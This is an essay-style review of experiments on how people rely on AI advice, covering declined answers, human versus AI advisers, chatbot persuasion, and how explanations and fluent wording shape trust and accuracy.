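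Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, those without AI declined 36% of the questions, and those who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment used recorded answers. This time, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, and those with access declined 3%. The remaining three experiments added money for some participants, and the researchers also scored how many answers were right.

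| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 (advice shown unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 (advice shown unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

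People with AI advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice led some people to give a wrong answer where they would have given a right one alone. In Study 2, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 among participants with no money at stake.

As a group, participants with AI and no money at stake did about as well as they would have by copying every suggestion. This rough comparison uses the recorded answers, three for each question. By the researchers' own answer key, at least one of the 18 was acceptable (that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green), and a second, that the football team's uniform was white with blue trim, was partly right. Someone who copied everything would have scored about 6% to 11%, and these participants scored between 7% and 11%.

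Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having a fluent answer available lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler explanation is that the threshold stayed the same and people believed they had found the answer. The confidence ratings fit this well, since a person who is 76% sure has much better reason to answer than one who is 30% sure.

Looking something up in an encyclopaedia also makes people less likely to say "I don't know", and few would call that a loss of judgment. None of the experiments gave people the same wrong answers from a website or another person, so they can't show that the effect is specific to AI. The researchers say they could not tell whether the cause was trust, fluency or a sense that committing to an answer was less risky.

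Average confidence without AI was only 30, so many of the right answers in that group were probably guesses. People who followed the AI may often have been replacing a guess with the answer of a normally knowledgeable source, rather than abandoning something they knew. Their mistake was to assume that a model that can answer most questions about films could answer these.

### What money did to refusals

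Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected payment for answering, in cents, is

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

so answering pays on average only if *p* is above 0.5. At the rates in Study 2, a typical participant without AI would have lost about 7 cents over the six questions, and one with AI about 38 cents. These participants did not know how unreliable the advice was, so Good's theorem offered them no protection.

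The researchers predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that having AI available would weaken this effect. The prediction about AI failed in all three experiments. In Study 3, for example, money raised refusals by about 9 points without AI and 6 points with it, and the difference between those increases could have been due to chance.

People with the AI remained less cautious than people without it, refusing far less often, but they could still respond to a reason for caution. Their response was proportionally stronger, because their refusals rose more than fourfold from a very low base, while refusals among people without AI rose by less than a third.

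Money also led people to consult the AI on fewer of the six questions, 4.9 instead of 5.4 in Study 2 and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Accuracy among those with AI improved in every experiment. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity for it. That seems fair, but the sums were tiny, and nobody knows whether a larger loss or a threat to someone's reputation would have brought refusals back to normal.

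### Advice that nobody asked for

In Study 4 the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question, like a summary above search results. Research on human advisers gives some reason to expect that people would resist such advice. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) cites a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal for the finding that egocentric discounting, the tendency to give an adviser's opinion less weight than one's own, is stronger when people have not asked for the advice.

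Participants showed little sign of such resistance to the AI, possibly because unrequested advice from a colleague or a parent can sound like criticism, whereas text on a screen may not. With no money at stake, they declined advice on 1% of the questions in Study 4 and 2% in Study 3, where they had to request it. They got slightly fewer answers right when the advice appeared without a request.

The comparison is not a strong test of whether asking matters. It is between two separate experiments, and people in Study 3 had asked for the advice on an average of 5.3 of the six questions, so showing it automatically exposed people to only a little more of it. A better experiment would use a task on which people seldom ask for help, and show the same advice to a random selection of those who asked and those who didn't.

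People who want to work something out for themselves could still value being able to avoid the advice. Participants in Study 3 who had money at stake left about a quarter of the questions unasked. Those in Study 4 could reject the answer but could not avoid seeing it.

### When following the AI is sensible

Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the recorded film answers were wrong nearly all the time. People who use a chatbot every day have usually found it right much more often, and they may have brought that expectation to the studies. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be the best policy when the system is more accurate than the person.

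Their first experiment can be used to estimate how accurate the chatbot would have to be for access to it to help. If it is right a share *q* of the time, and people treat it as they did in the experiment, their average accuracy is

71.0*q* + 31.5(1 − *q*)

which exceeds the 45.8% that people achieved alone once *q* is above about 0.36. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, people would get about 69% of the questions right.

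That is a large improvement, but it is still far below the 95% they would achieve by copying every answer. Most of the shortfall comes from questions on which people never consulted the chatbot. Whether the same behaviour looks like serious over-reliance or serious under-reliance depends on how good the adviser is.

The calculation assumes that people would treat a better chatbot the same way, but they might not. They would probably consult it more, and they might check it less because they would rarely find a mistake. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers to the same extent.

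GPT-4o dates from 2024. When Marcoccia and colleagues put their film questions to the newer GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models often answered correctly, although all three got the character's car wrong. The experiments give a reasonable idea of what happens when a suggestion is wrong, but they don't show how often people now receive wrong suggestions.

People are also more selective in some settings than these puzzles suggest. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI justified its moral advice. Participants seldom adopted badly justified advice. People can judge a moral argument on its merits, which they can't do with a claim about the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen.

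### Acting on personal advice weeks later

Personal decisions differ from quiz questions because people know more about their own lives than a chatbot does and have time to reconsider. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied such decisions for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They recruited 2,302 people, representative of the British population, to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies. The researchers told everyone to treat the advice with caution and contacted them again two to three weeks later.

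About 75% of participants who had discussed a personal problem with the chatbot said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had talked about hobbies. The high figure in the control group suggests that part of the 75% reflects a general readiness to report following advice, or the ease of following small suggestions. Some participants may also have already planned to do what the chatbot suggested. Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' own reports, which people may shade to please the researchers or misremember.

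Giving the chatbot access to a participant's personal details raised the reported rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect was small, but the researchers assigned access at random, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain it. A chatbot that remembers months of conversation would have much more information about the user.

The rate stayed above 60% even when another AI model rated the advice as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or slow to carry out. Luettgau and colleagues think this may show that people fail to adjust their reliance to the risk. It could equally mean that the advice was sensible. Their safety filter flagged very little of it, and on review they judged only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful, all of which the filter had blocked. Evidence of poor judgment would require knowing whether people also followed bad advice, and giving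 them bad advice would have been unethical.

The advice had no lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards than those who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported feeling better than those who did not, but the same was true of suggestions about hobbies. People who are ready to change their lives may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better, whatever the advice is.

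## Whether AI advice counts for more than human advice

The chatbot experiments above had no human adviser for comparison, but other researchers have compared human and algorithmic advice for more than a decade. Some have found that people favour human advice, while others have found that people give more weight to the algorithm's. One recent team found that most of its participants preferred human advisers but that AI advice influenced them just as much.

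### Aversion, appreciation and the freedom to adjust

In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people forecast outcomes such as the success of business students, then choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. They forgave the human more readily for similar mistakes.

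Logg and colleagues (2019) gave people numerical advice and said that it came either from an algorithm or from other people. Participants had not seen the adviser make mistakes, and they could move their own estimates part of the way toward the advice. They relied more on the advice when told it came from an algorithm, both when estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph and when predicting where songs would rank in the charts. The difference shrank when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

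These results are compatible because people who trust an algorithm can lose that trust after seeing it make a mistake, and someone may be willing to consider its number without wanting to be bound by it.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants adjust a model's forecasts. This made people much more willing to use the model, even though it was no more accurate, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. People who would refuse to hand a decision to a program may therefore accept most of its output if they can change it. However, Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, cite a study by Tse and colleagues in which greater freedom over the final decision led people to over-rely on an algorithm even when it performed poorly.

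### Deciders and bystanders

Later studies still produced conflicting results. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier research, explains part of the conflict by separating people who must accept or reject a recommendation (deciders) from people who only judge what it says (bystanders). According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, deciders generally preferred human advice to AI advice, and bystanders showed no significant preference. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan if a human had recommended it, but they rated AI-generated plans just as highly when they did not have to act on them.

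The deciders' preference for human recommendations was weaker when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little to do with them personally. Surveys in which people rate AI-written advice may therefore miss a reluctance that appears only when they have to act on it. But people who generally prefer human recommendations may still consider AI ones, and the preference may not apply to every human adviser or task.

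### GPT-4, fellow students and linguists

Fu and Hanaki's own experiment shows that whether AI advice counts for more than human advice depends heavily on who the human adviser is. In 2023 and 2024, 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what share of each a human had written. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had written all of ten articles and the second part of ten others. After making a first estimate, each student saw an estimate from either GPT-4 or another participant and could revise their own. Students earned more for accurate estimates but did not learn how they had done until the end.

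The average weight of advice was 0.592 for GPT-4 and 0.326 for fellow students. Accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.703 to 0.734 in the group given AI advice and from 0.713 to 0.727 in the group given human advice. Fu and Hanaki conclude that AI helped mainly because its advice was better.

Better advice is unlikely to explain much of the AI group's larger improvement, because GPT-4's advice scored 0.721 for accuracy on average and the students' advice 0.719. The researchers estimate that an extra point of advice quality raises final accuracy by a little over half a point, or about 0.7 points when the advice comes from AI. The 0.002 gap would then account for about 0.001 of final accuracy, less than a tenth of the AI group's 0.017 advantage in improvement. The averages don't capture how errors were distributed, which differed somewhat between the two sets of advice.

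A more likely explanation is that students made more use of the AI's advice. Both kinds of advice were about as accurate as the students' own first estimates, so the precision benchmark is a weight of roughly 0.5 if the errors are independent. The students gave GPT-4's advice slightly more weight than that and their classmates' advice much less. They may have relied on the AI a little too much, but their larger mistake was underusing their classmates' advice. Heavier reliance also explains why good advice helped more and bad advice did more harm in the AI group.

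In 2025 the researchers ran the experiment again with 133 other students and added advice from academic linguists. Students gave the linguists' advice an average weight of 0.551, compared with 0.505 for ChatGPT's advice and 0.322 for advice from earlier student participants. Yet the linguists' advice was the least accurate of the three, at 0.692, perhaps partly because they had no financial incentive to answer correctly. Students could not see how accurate any adviser was, and seem to have relied on the linguists' credentials.

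Participants gave ChatGPT's advice less weight in 2025 than in the original experiment. Fu and Hanaki suggest that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI text had changed, although they had also moved a questionnaire from after the task to before it. Experience with ChatGPT does not seem to explain how much people relied on it, since students who used it more often in daily life did not give its advice more weight.

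### Preferring a human and following the AI anyway

Researchers at City St George's, University of London, ran investment experiments with more than 1,250 participants, reported in November 2026, according to Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report. Participants first said whether they would rather have advice from a human or an AI. They then made investment decisions with real money at stake, received recommendations from a randomly assigned adviser, and could revise their decisions. Most preferred a human, but the researchers found no difference in how much human and AI advice changed their decisions.

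The study appears to have grown out of work by Musso and Kappes (2023), who had 138 people play an investment game for 32 rounds and another 578 play for 26. If dislike of AI greatly reduced the influence of its advice, a sample of this size would probably have revealed it, but failing to find a difference does not prove that human and AI advice had exactly the same influence.

The researchers compare the result to learning styles, since someone may prefer watching videos but learn more from reading. On their account, distrust affects whom people choose to ask, but not what they do with an answer once they have it. Random assignment removed that choice, which is where a preference would normally take effect. Outside the laboratory, someone who dislikes AI may avoid its mistakes by never opening the chatbot. If they see its answer anyway, perhaps through a search engine or an employer, their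 dislike may offer little protection. The researchers also note that young people dislike AI more than older people do, but use it more.

Attitudes seemed to matter more in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 295 people saw 80 faces, half real and half AI-generated, beside guidance that supposedly came from humans or from AI. The guidance was right only half the time, no better than chance. Among people given supposed AI guidance, those with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at telling real faces from fake ones, but trust in people made no such difference for those given supposed human guidance.

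Pearson and colleagues suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to bias people, but this goes further than their evidence. They could not assign attitudes at random, and people who like AI may differ in other ways that affect how well they judge faces. General trust in people is also not an exact counterpart to an attitude toward AI, since someone can trust people and still doubt their ability to spot a fake face. The study gives some reason to worry about how AI guidance affects people who like AI, but it does not show that AI guidance misled people more than human guidance did overall.

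### When the adviser can argue back

The Osaka students saw only a number, but a chatbot can argue for its recommendation. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was clearly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share who chose it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved people toward the fund they promoted, but significantly less.

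That comparison doesn't show whether the chatbot did better because it made better arguments or because people respond differently to AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds in every conversation but presented itself either as an AI or as a person. People argued less when they thought they were talking to an AI. They used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own position, and were more likely to end up agreeing with the AI.

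Tomaino suggests that people argue less with an AI because they enjoy changing someone's mind and see little point in trying with a machine whose views seem fixed. Arguing makes people think of reasons for what they already believe, so those who don't argue are easier to persuade. The AI's advantage shrank when participants believed they could persuade it or had the goal of doing so. It disappeared when they received a single message they could not answer. An AI label may therefore make an adviser more influential in conversation but not in a written recommendation.

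### A banker in the loop

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, compared AI advice with professional human advice in two branches of a large German savings bank. They trained a model to predict whether personal loans would default, and 27 of the bank's advisers used its risk ratings when recommending whether to invest. The advisers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were about as accurate.

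In autumn 2021, 130 customers then decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, saw a recommendation for each, and decided again. One group received the AI's advice. Another received the advice that bankers had most often given after seeing the AI's ratings, and was told that it came from a banker who worked with AI. The rest received the same bankers' advice with no mention of AI.

Customers' final decisions matched the advice about 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with the AI than when it came from the AI alone. This estimate adjusts for differences in the advice, which varied between the groups for six of the ten loans. On the four loans with identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% without. Concealing the AI's role made no significant difference, which suggests that customers were responding to the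 banker rather than to the combination of banker and AI.

The gap was about 21 points on riskier loans and 9 on safer ones, though the gap on safer loans could have been due to chance. Yang and colleagues think a banker's involvement made customers more comfortable with an uncertain decision, rather than leading them to expect better advice. In an online follow-up, all 87 participants saw the same recommendations and learned that the adviser was right about 70% of the time. They followed the advice in 71% of cases when a banker was involved and 65% when one wasn't. This smaller gap became clearer only after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants.

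The customers took part about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so bank customers may now react differently to AI advice. But people have shown a similar preference for human involvement in more recent hypothetical scenarios. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* describes one with 376 participants, who were more likely to listen to their partner's investment advice than to an AI's, whether or not the partner had used AI.

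### The case that people use AI too little

People can give AI more weight than a fellow student and still rely on it too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, make the fullest case that people give AI too little weight. In July 2024 they had 1,501 Americans judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. Each statement appeared with GPT-4o's probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, and learned after each statement whether they were right.

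Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by always following the AI, but the comparison varied widely between cases. When the AI rated a statement at 50%, and so gave no useful guidance, participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it.

In September 2024 the researchers tested several ways of dividing the work between the AI and a new group of participants:

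| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, seeing the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% |
| AI when it is confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% |

Showing people the AI's estimates helped, but they did best when they had no say in the cases where the AI was confident. In the remaining cases, showing the estimates made almost no difference because they were too uncertain.

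To find out why people under-responded, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined the AI's probability with their own evidence. A simplified version of the calculation is

log-odds of final judgment = *b* × log-odds from AI + *c* × log-odds from own evidence

where the log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, the correct value of both *b* and *c* is 1. The participants' values were about 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own evidence.

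Suppose an AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, and a person's own evidence, correctly assessed, points to 30%. Combining the two properly gives 63%. Someone who weights them as the participants did gets 44% and calls the statement false. They take the AI's estimate nearly at face value but treat their own evidence as much stronger than it is.

In the researchers' fuller model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the underweighting of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. The overconfidence is also visible without the model, since 29% of the statements that participants in the original experiment rated as certainly false were true. Professionals may differ, as an earlier study found that radiologists neglected the AI's information but were not overconfident in their own.

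As AI improves, people lose more accuracy by under-using its advice. On the same task, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right 86.4% of the time, and some of its apparent errors were due to faulty or ambiguous labels in the database. Agarwal and colleagues predict that people who saw its estimates and could overrule them would be right 83.0% of the time, assuming they responded to its estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. People might learn to defer to a better system, but participants in the experiment remained overconfident despite feedback after every statement.

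### Less effort without more deference

The same participants also worked less when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on statements it rated at 100% than on those it rated at 50%. Across all statements, seeing the AI's estimates reduced the time they took, their use of outside sources and their clicks on a search link by roughly 10%.

Checking less when the AI is confident resembles automation bias, but people who do it can still under-respond to the AI's rating, because gathering evidence and weighing it are separate steps. Someone who sees a rating of 95% may skip a web search, then overrule the AI because of a half-remembered fact. Checking less is also partly sensible when a calibrated system is nearly certain. The reduced effort made people's own evidence only slightly worse, mostly on statements the AI confidently rated as false.

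### What divides the studies

Whether people seem to accept or resist AI advice depends partly on whether researchers measure preference or behaviour. The City St George's participants said they would rather hear from humans, but their decisions did not show this preference. The bank customers, however, still favoured human advice when making actual decisions. The human adviser's status may explain some of the difference, since the bank used professionals and the Osaka students gave the most weight to linguists, then to ChatGPT, then to each other.

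The task also affects whether people prefer human or AI advice. Fu and Hanaki cite research by Castelo and colleagues in which people were more reluctant to use algorithms for subjective tasks than for objective ones. The meta-analysis found a stronger preference for humans in decisions that felt personal, and the bank's customers wanted a banker most when the investment was risky. But financial stakes alone can't explain the pattern, because the City St George's participants also risked real money and followed both advisers equally.

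Feedback can increase or decrease reliance. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants abandoned a model after seeing it make mistakes, but the fact-checkers saw GPT-4o make many mistakes and still gave its estimates nearly the right weight. One possible reason is that GPT-4o gave probabilities. A 70% estimate is not necessarily a mistake when the less likely outcome occurs, whereas a single-number forecast is usually wrong.

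That difference in presentation may also help to reconcile the fact-checking results with the over-reliance in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The fact-checkers knew how sure the AI was and had to make their own judgment, while the chatbot presented right and wrong answers in the same way. The AI's performance also differed. GPT-4o's confident estimates were usually right, so most of the mistakes people could make with them involved relying on them too little, whereas the chatbot gave people many more chances to over-rely.

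## How fluent wording and explanations lend authority

Shaw and Nave's chatbot explained its answers, while Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers saw only probabilities, which may partly explain why people followed the chatbot so readily. The prose itself may make AI suggestions persuasive, since language models write smoothly whether or not they are right. There is fairly good evidence that explanations can make people rely on AI more, but much less evidence that smooth writing is the reason.

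### What fluency is

Fluency is how easily people can read a text and take it in, whatever its truth. Suppose a chatbot looks at a photograph and writes, "This mole is probably harmless because its border is even." It could make the same claim less fluently by writing, "Harmlessness is, in view of the evenness of its border, probably attributable to this mole." Four other properties can change while the fluency stays about the same:

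- accuracy, if the mole turns out to be a melanoma;
- expressed confidence, if "probably" becomes "certainly";
- length, if the chatbot adds a paragraph about moles in general;
- the quality of the reasons, if the chatbot cites something irrelevant, such as the mole being on the left arm.

When a model explains its answer, the answer tends to be longer and give more reasons, and it may sound more confident. Most experiments compare answers with and without explanations, so they can't show which of these differences affected people.

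Explaining why an answer is right is also different from describing how the model reached it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud as they solved problems with ChatGPT. Many of them, especially those who knew little about language models, took its explanations as roughly faithful descriptions of how it had reached its answers. Users cannot reliably check whether this is true.

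### Why an easy read might persuade

People tend to treat ease of reading as a sign of truth. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People were more likely to judge a statement true if it was easy to read. Text colour has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so this experiment isolates the effect of fluency better than most studies of AI do. But its participants had little else to go on, unlike a doctor or a judge considering an AI's suggestion.

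A coherent explanation may also replace checking, because readers who can follow every step may feel they understand why the conclusion is right and see less need to look at the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports some direct evidence from eye tracking. When the AI explained its advice, participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. But they accepted the advice no more often than before, and three missed the explanations entirely.

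Finally, an explanation gives people a reason they can repeat to others. An evaluator who rejects a funding proposal may have to tell a colleague why, and a paragraph about the proposal's missing budget is a stronger answer than saying that the program recommended rejection. Having such a reason could make a suggestion easier to act on, even for someone who isn't fully convinced by it.

### The MIT Solve experiment

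In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had 72 experts and 156 community screeners assess 48 real proposals for the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, an MIT Solve competition that funds projects with a social purpose. The evaluators decided whether each proposal was good enough for the next round, using both factual criteria and criteria that called for judgment. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale. They collected 3,002 decisions.

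Evaluators' decisions matched GPT-4's recommendations 54% of the time when the recommendations were hidden and about 75% of the time when they were visible, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article by the consultancy Okoone on the newest version of the research. When recommendations were visible, the rate was roughly the same with and without a rationale. Seeing a recommendation therefore raised agreement by about 21 percentage points, and most of the 75% would have occurred anyway.

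*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that bare AI recommendations brought evaluators' decisions closer to those of four human experts, the researchers' measure of quality, but recommendations with a rationale did not. Evaluators who read a rationale were also less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to evaluators relying on persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

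Rationales could do this without raising overall agreement because they changed which recommendations people followed. Evaluators became particularly likely to follow advice to reject a proposal. They let through fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but turned down substantially more that the experts would have advanced. Suppose, in every 100 decisions, rationales led people to follow five more recommendations to reject and five fewer recommendations to accept. The agreement rate would stay the same, but evaluators would reject ten more proposals.

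The evidence that rationales added nothing to the benefit of the AI is stronger than the evidence that they cancelled it. In a 2025 version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. In both versions, decisions were no better with a rationale than with a bare recommendation. The decisions were also judged only against expert opinion, and nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

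In an earlier analysis, Lane and colleagues found that rationales made no difference when the AI recommended failing a proposal on factual grounds. On criteria that called for judgment, people followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave a rationale, and experts were as susceptible as the community screeners. People may rely on a persuasive explanation when they can't look up the answer. Or the rationales may have raised considerations that evaluators had overlooked, in which case being swayed by them would not be a mistake.

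Some evaluators seem to have used the rationales to check the AI. In mouse-tracking data, those who clicked more on the AI's factual objections were more likely to overrule them, particularly when the AI had given reasons. But people chose how much to click, and some may have already disagreed with the AI and been looking for reasons to overrule it.

Okoone also explains why evaluators might be more easily persuaded to reject a proposal than to accept it. People tend to give negative information more weight than positive information, and rejecting a proposal avoids the risk of backing a failure. A written case against the proposal then gives evaluators a ready-made justification. The MIT Solve experiment did not test that last idea, because it did not vary whether evaluators had to defend their decisions to someone else.

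### Good explanations for wrong answers

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues controlled both whether an AI's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, so they could compare more precisely the effects of explanations on right and wrong answers. They gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered each one and was right half the time. Its answer came alone, with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, or with both the explanation and the links.

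| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages participants' accuracy on the questions Theta got right and their accuracy on those it got wrong. Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

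Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and less curious. When a wrong answer came without sources, 28% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if the answer included an explanation, compared with 65% if it didn't. People rated how well the explanations justified the answers at about 5.5 out of 7, whether the answers were right or wrong. They evidently couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one, at least on questions they knew very little about.

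Despite this, explanations slightly improved overall accuracy. They raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by less than 5. On these figures, adding an explanation improves accuracy if the AI is right more than about 30% of the time, which most current systems easily exceed on ordinary questions. But when people already have sources, an explanation helps only if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, because it undoes much of the protection that sources give against wrong answers.

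A study in *Nature Medicine* (August 2026) found a more harmful effect among people without medical training. Orson Xu of Columbia University and colleagues had 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin conditions from images. According to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong AI diagnoses reduced lay people's accuracy by 14.6% when shown alone and by 21.1% when a language model explained them. Correct diagnoses improved accuracy by 13.4% when explained, more than when shown alone. The explanations often cited ambiguous image features that sounded plausible to people who didn't know what to look for.

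Physicians were harder to mislead. AI predictions improved their accuracy by 25.8% without an explanation and by 17.7% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did make the physicians' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the same explanation "can help an expert and mislead a beginner". The text was at least as easy to read for the physicians as for everyone else, which counts against the simplest version of the fluency theory and suggests that fluency may matter mainly to people who can't judge the content.

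### Changing the wording and keeping the claim

Testing whether wording itself matters requires varying it while keeping the suggestion the same. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. They asked 320 people to judge 20 cases each, predicting either whether someone had a high income or whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and some also saw an explanation that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The three styles were similar in length and reading difficulty, and the explanations appeared one word at a time to encourage people to read them.

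The researchers found that people followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Making the explanation more persuasive didn't increase reliance further, and reliance seemed to fall when the style was extreme. Accuracy was about the same in every group. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to make people follow the AI more and judge less accurately. A further analysis suggested that accuracy didn't improve because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

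People seem to respond to having an explanation at all, rather than to how persuasively it is worded. But the study tested persuasive style more than fluency. All three versions were easy to read, and the most persuasive one used exaggerated and manipulative language that may have put people off. Marusich and colleagues also cite work by Martens and colleagues in which most people found a narrative more convincing than a technical explanation, but were no more likely to agree with the AI after reading it.

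Length and expressed confidence have clearer effects, at least on how much people believe an answer. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect how sure the model was brought people's confidence closer to its actual accuracy. Some of the apparent effect of good prose may therefore come from its length and confident tone.

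People do notice some flaws in fluent text. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. Participants still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. The same model wrote all the explanations in much the same style, so people must have paid some attention to the content. But with only three contradictory explanations, the gap may partly come from differences between the questions.

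The claim that fluency itself gives AI suggestions their authority is plausible but mostly untested. To test it directly, researchers would show people smooth and clumsy versions of the same suggestions, keeping the reasons, length and stated confidence the same. They would need to include both right and wrong suggestions, and measure what people decided as well as how sure they felt.

### Explanations that people can check

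Explanations are more useful when people have evidence at hand to compare them with. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen and colleagues that produced opposite results on two kinds of problem. In one experiment, 27 people chose the shape that completed a visual pattern. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they also saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy.

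Another 100 people solved the same kind of puzzle, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. When the AI was wrong, people who read a language model's explanation found the right answer 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the model's estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. With 20 people in each group, the differences between the four kinds of support in how often people overcame the AI's errors narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers first called their paper *The Persuasion Paradox*, but in August 2026 they gave it a more cautious title and removed the word "persuasion" from the text.

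Explanations helped much more on logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 60% of these, and 80 participants saw its answers in one of four forms. Those who read a language model's explanation got 72.5% right. They were the only group to do better than the AI, and they corrected its mistakes most often. Participants got 55.5% right with an expert's explanation, 48.5% with the answer alone and 47.0% with a stated probability.

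SmarterArticles suggests that the reason is how easy each explanation is to check. If a model's explanation is that an argument confuses correlation with cause, the reader can check this against the passage. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes a pattern in words, which the reader has to turn back into a pattern, and many people won't make that effort. The two experiments also used different models and styles of explanation, so comparing them can't prove that ease of checking is the reason.

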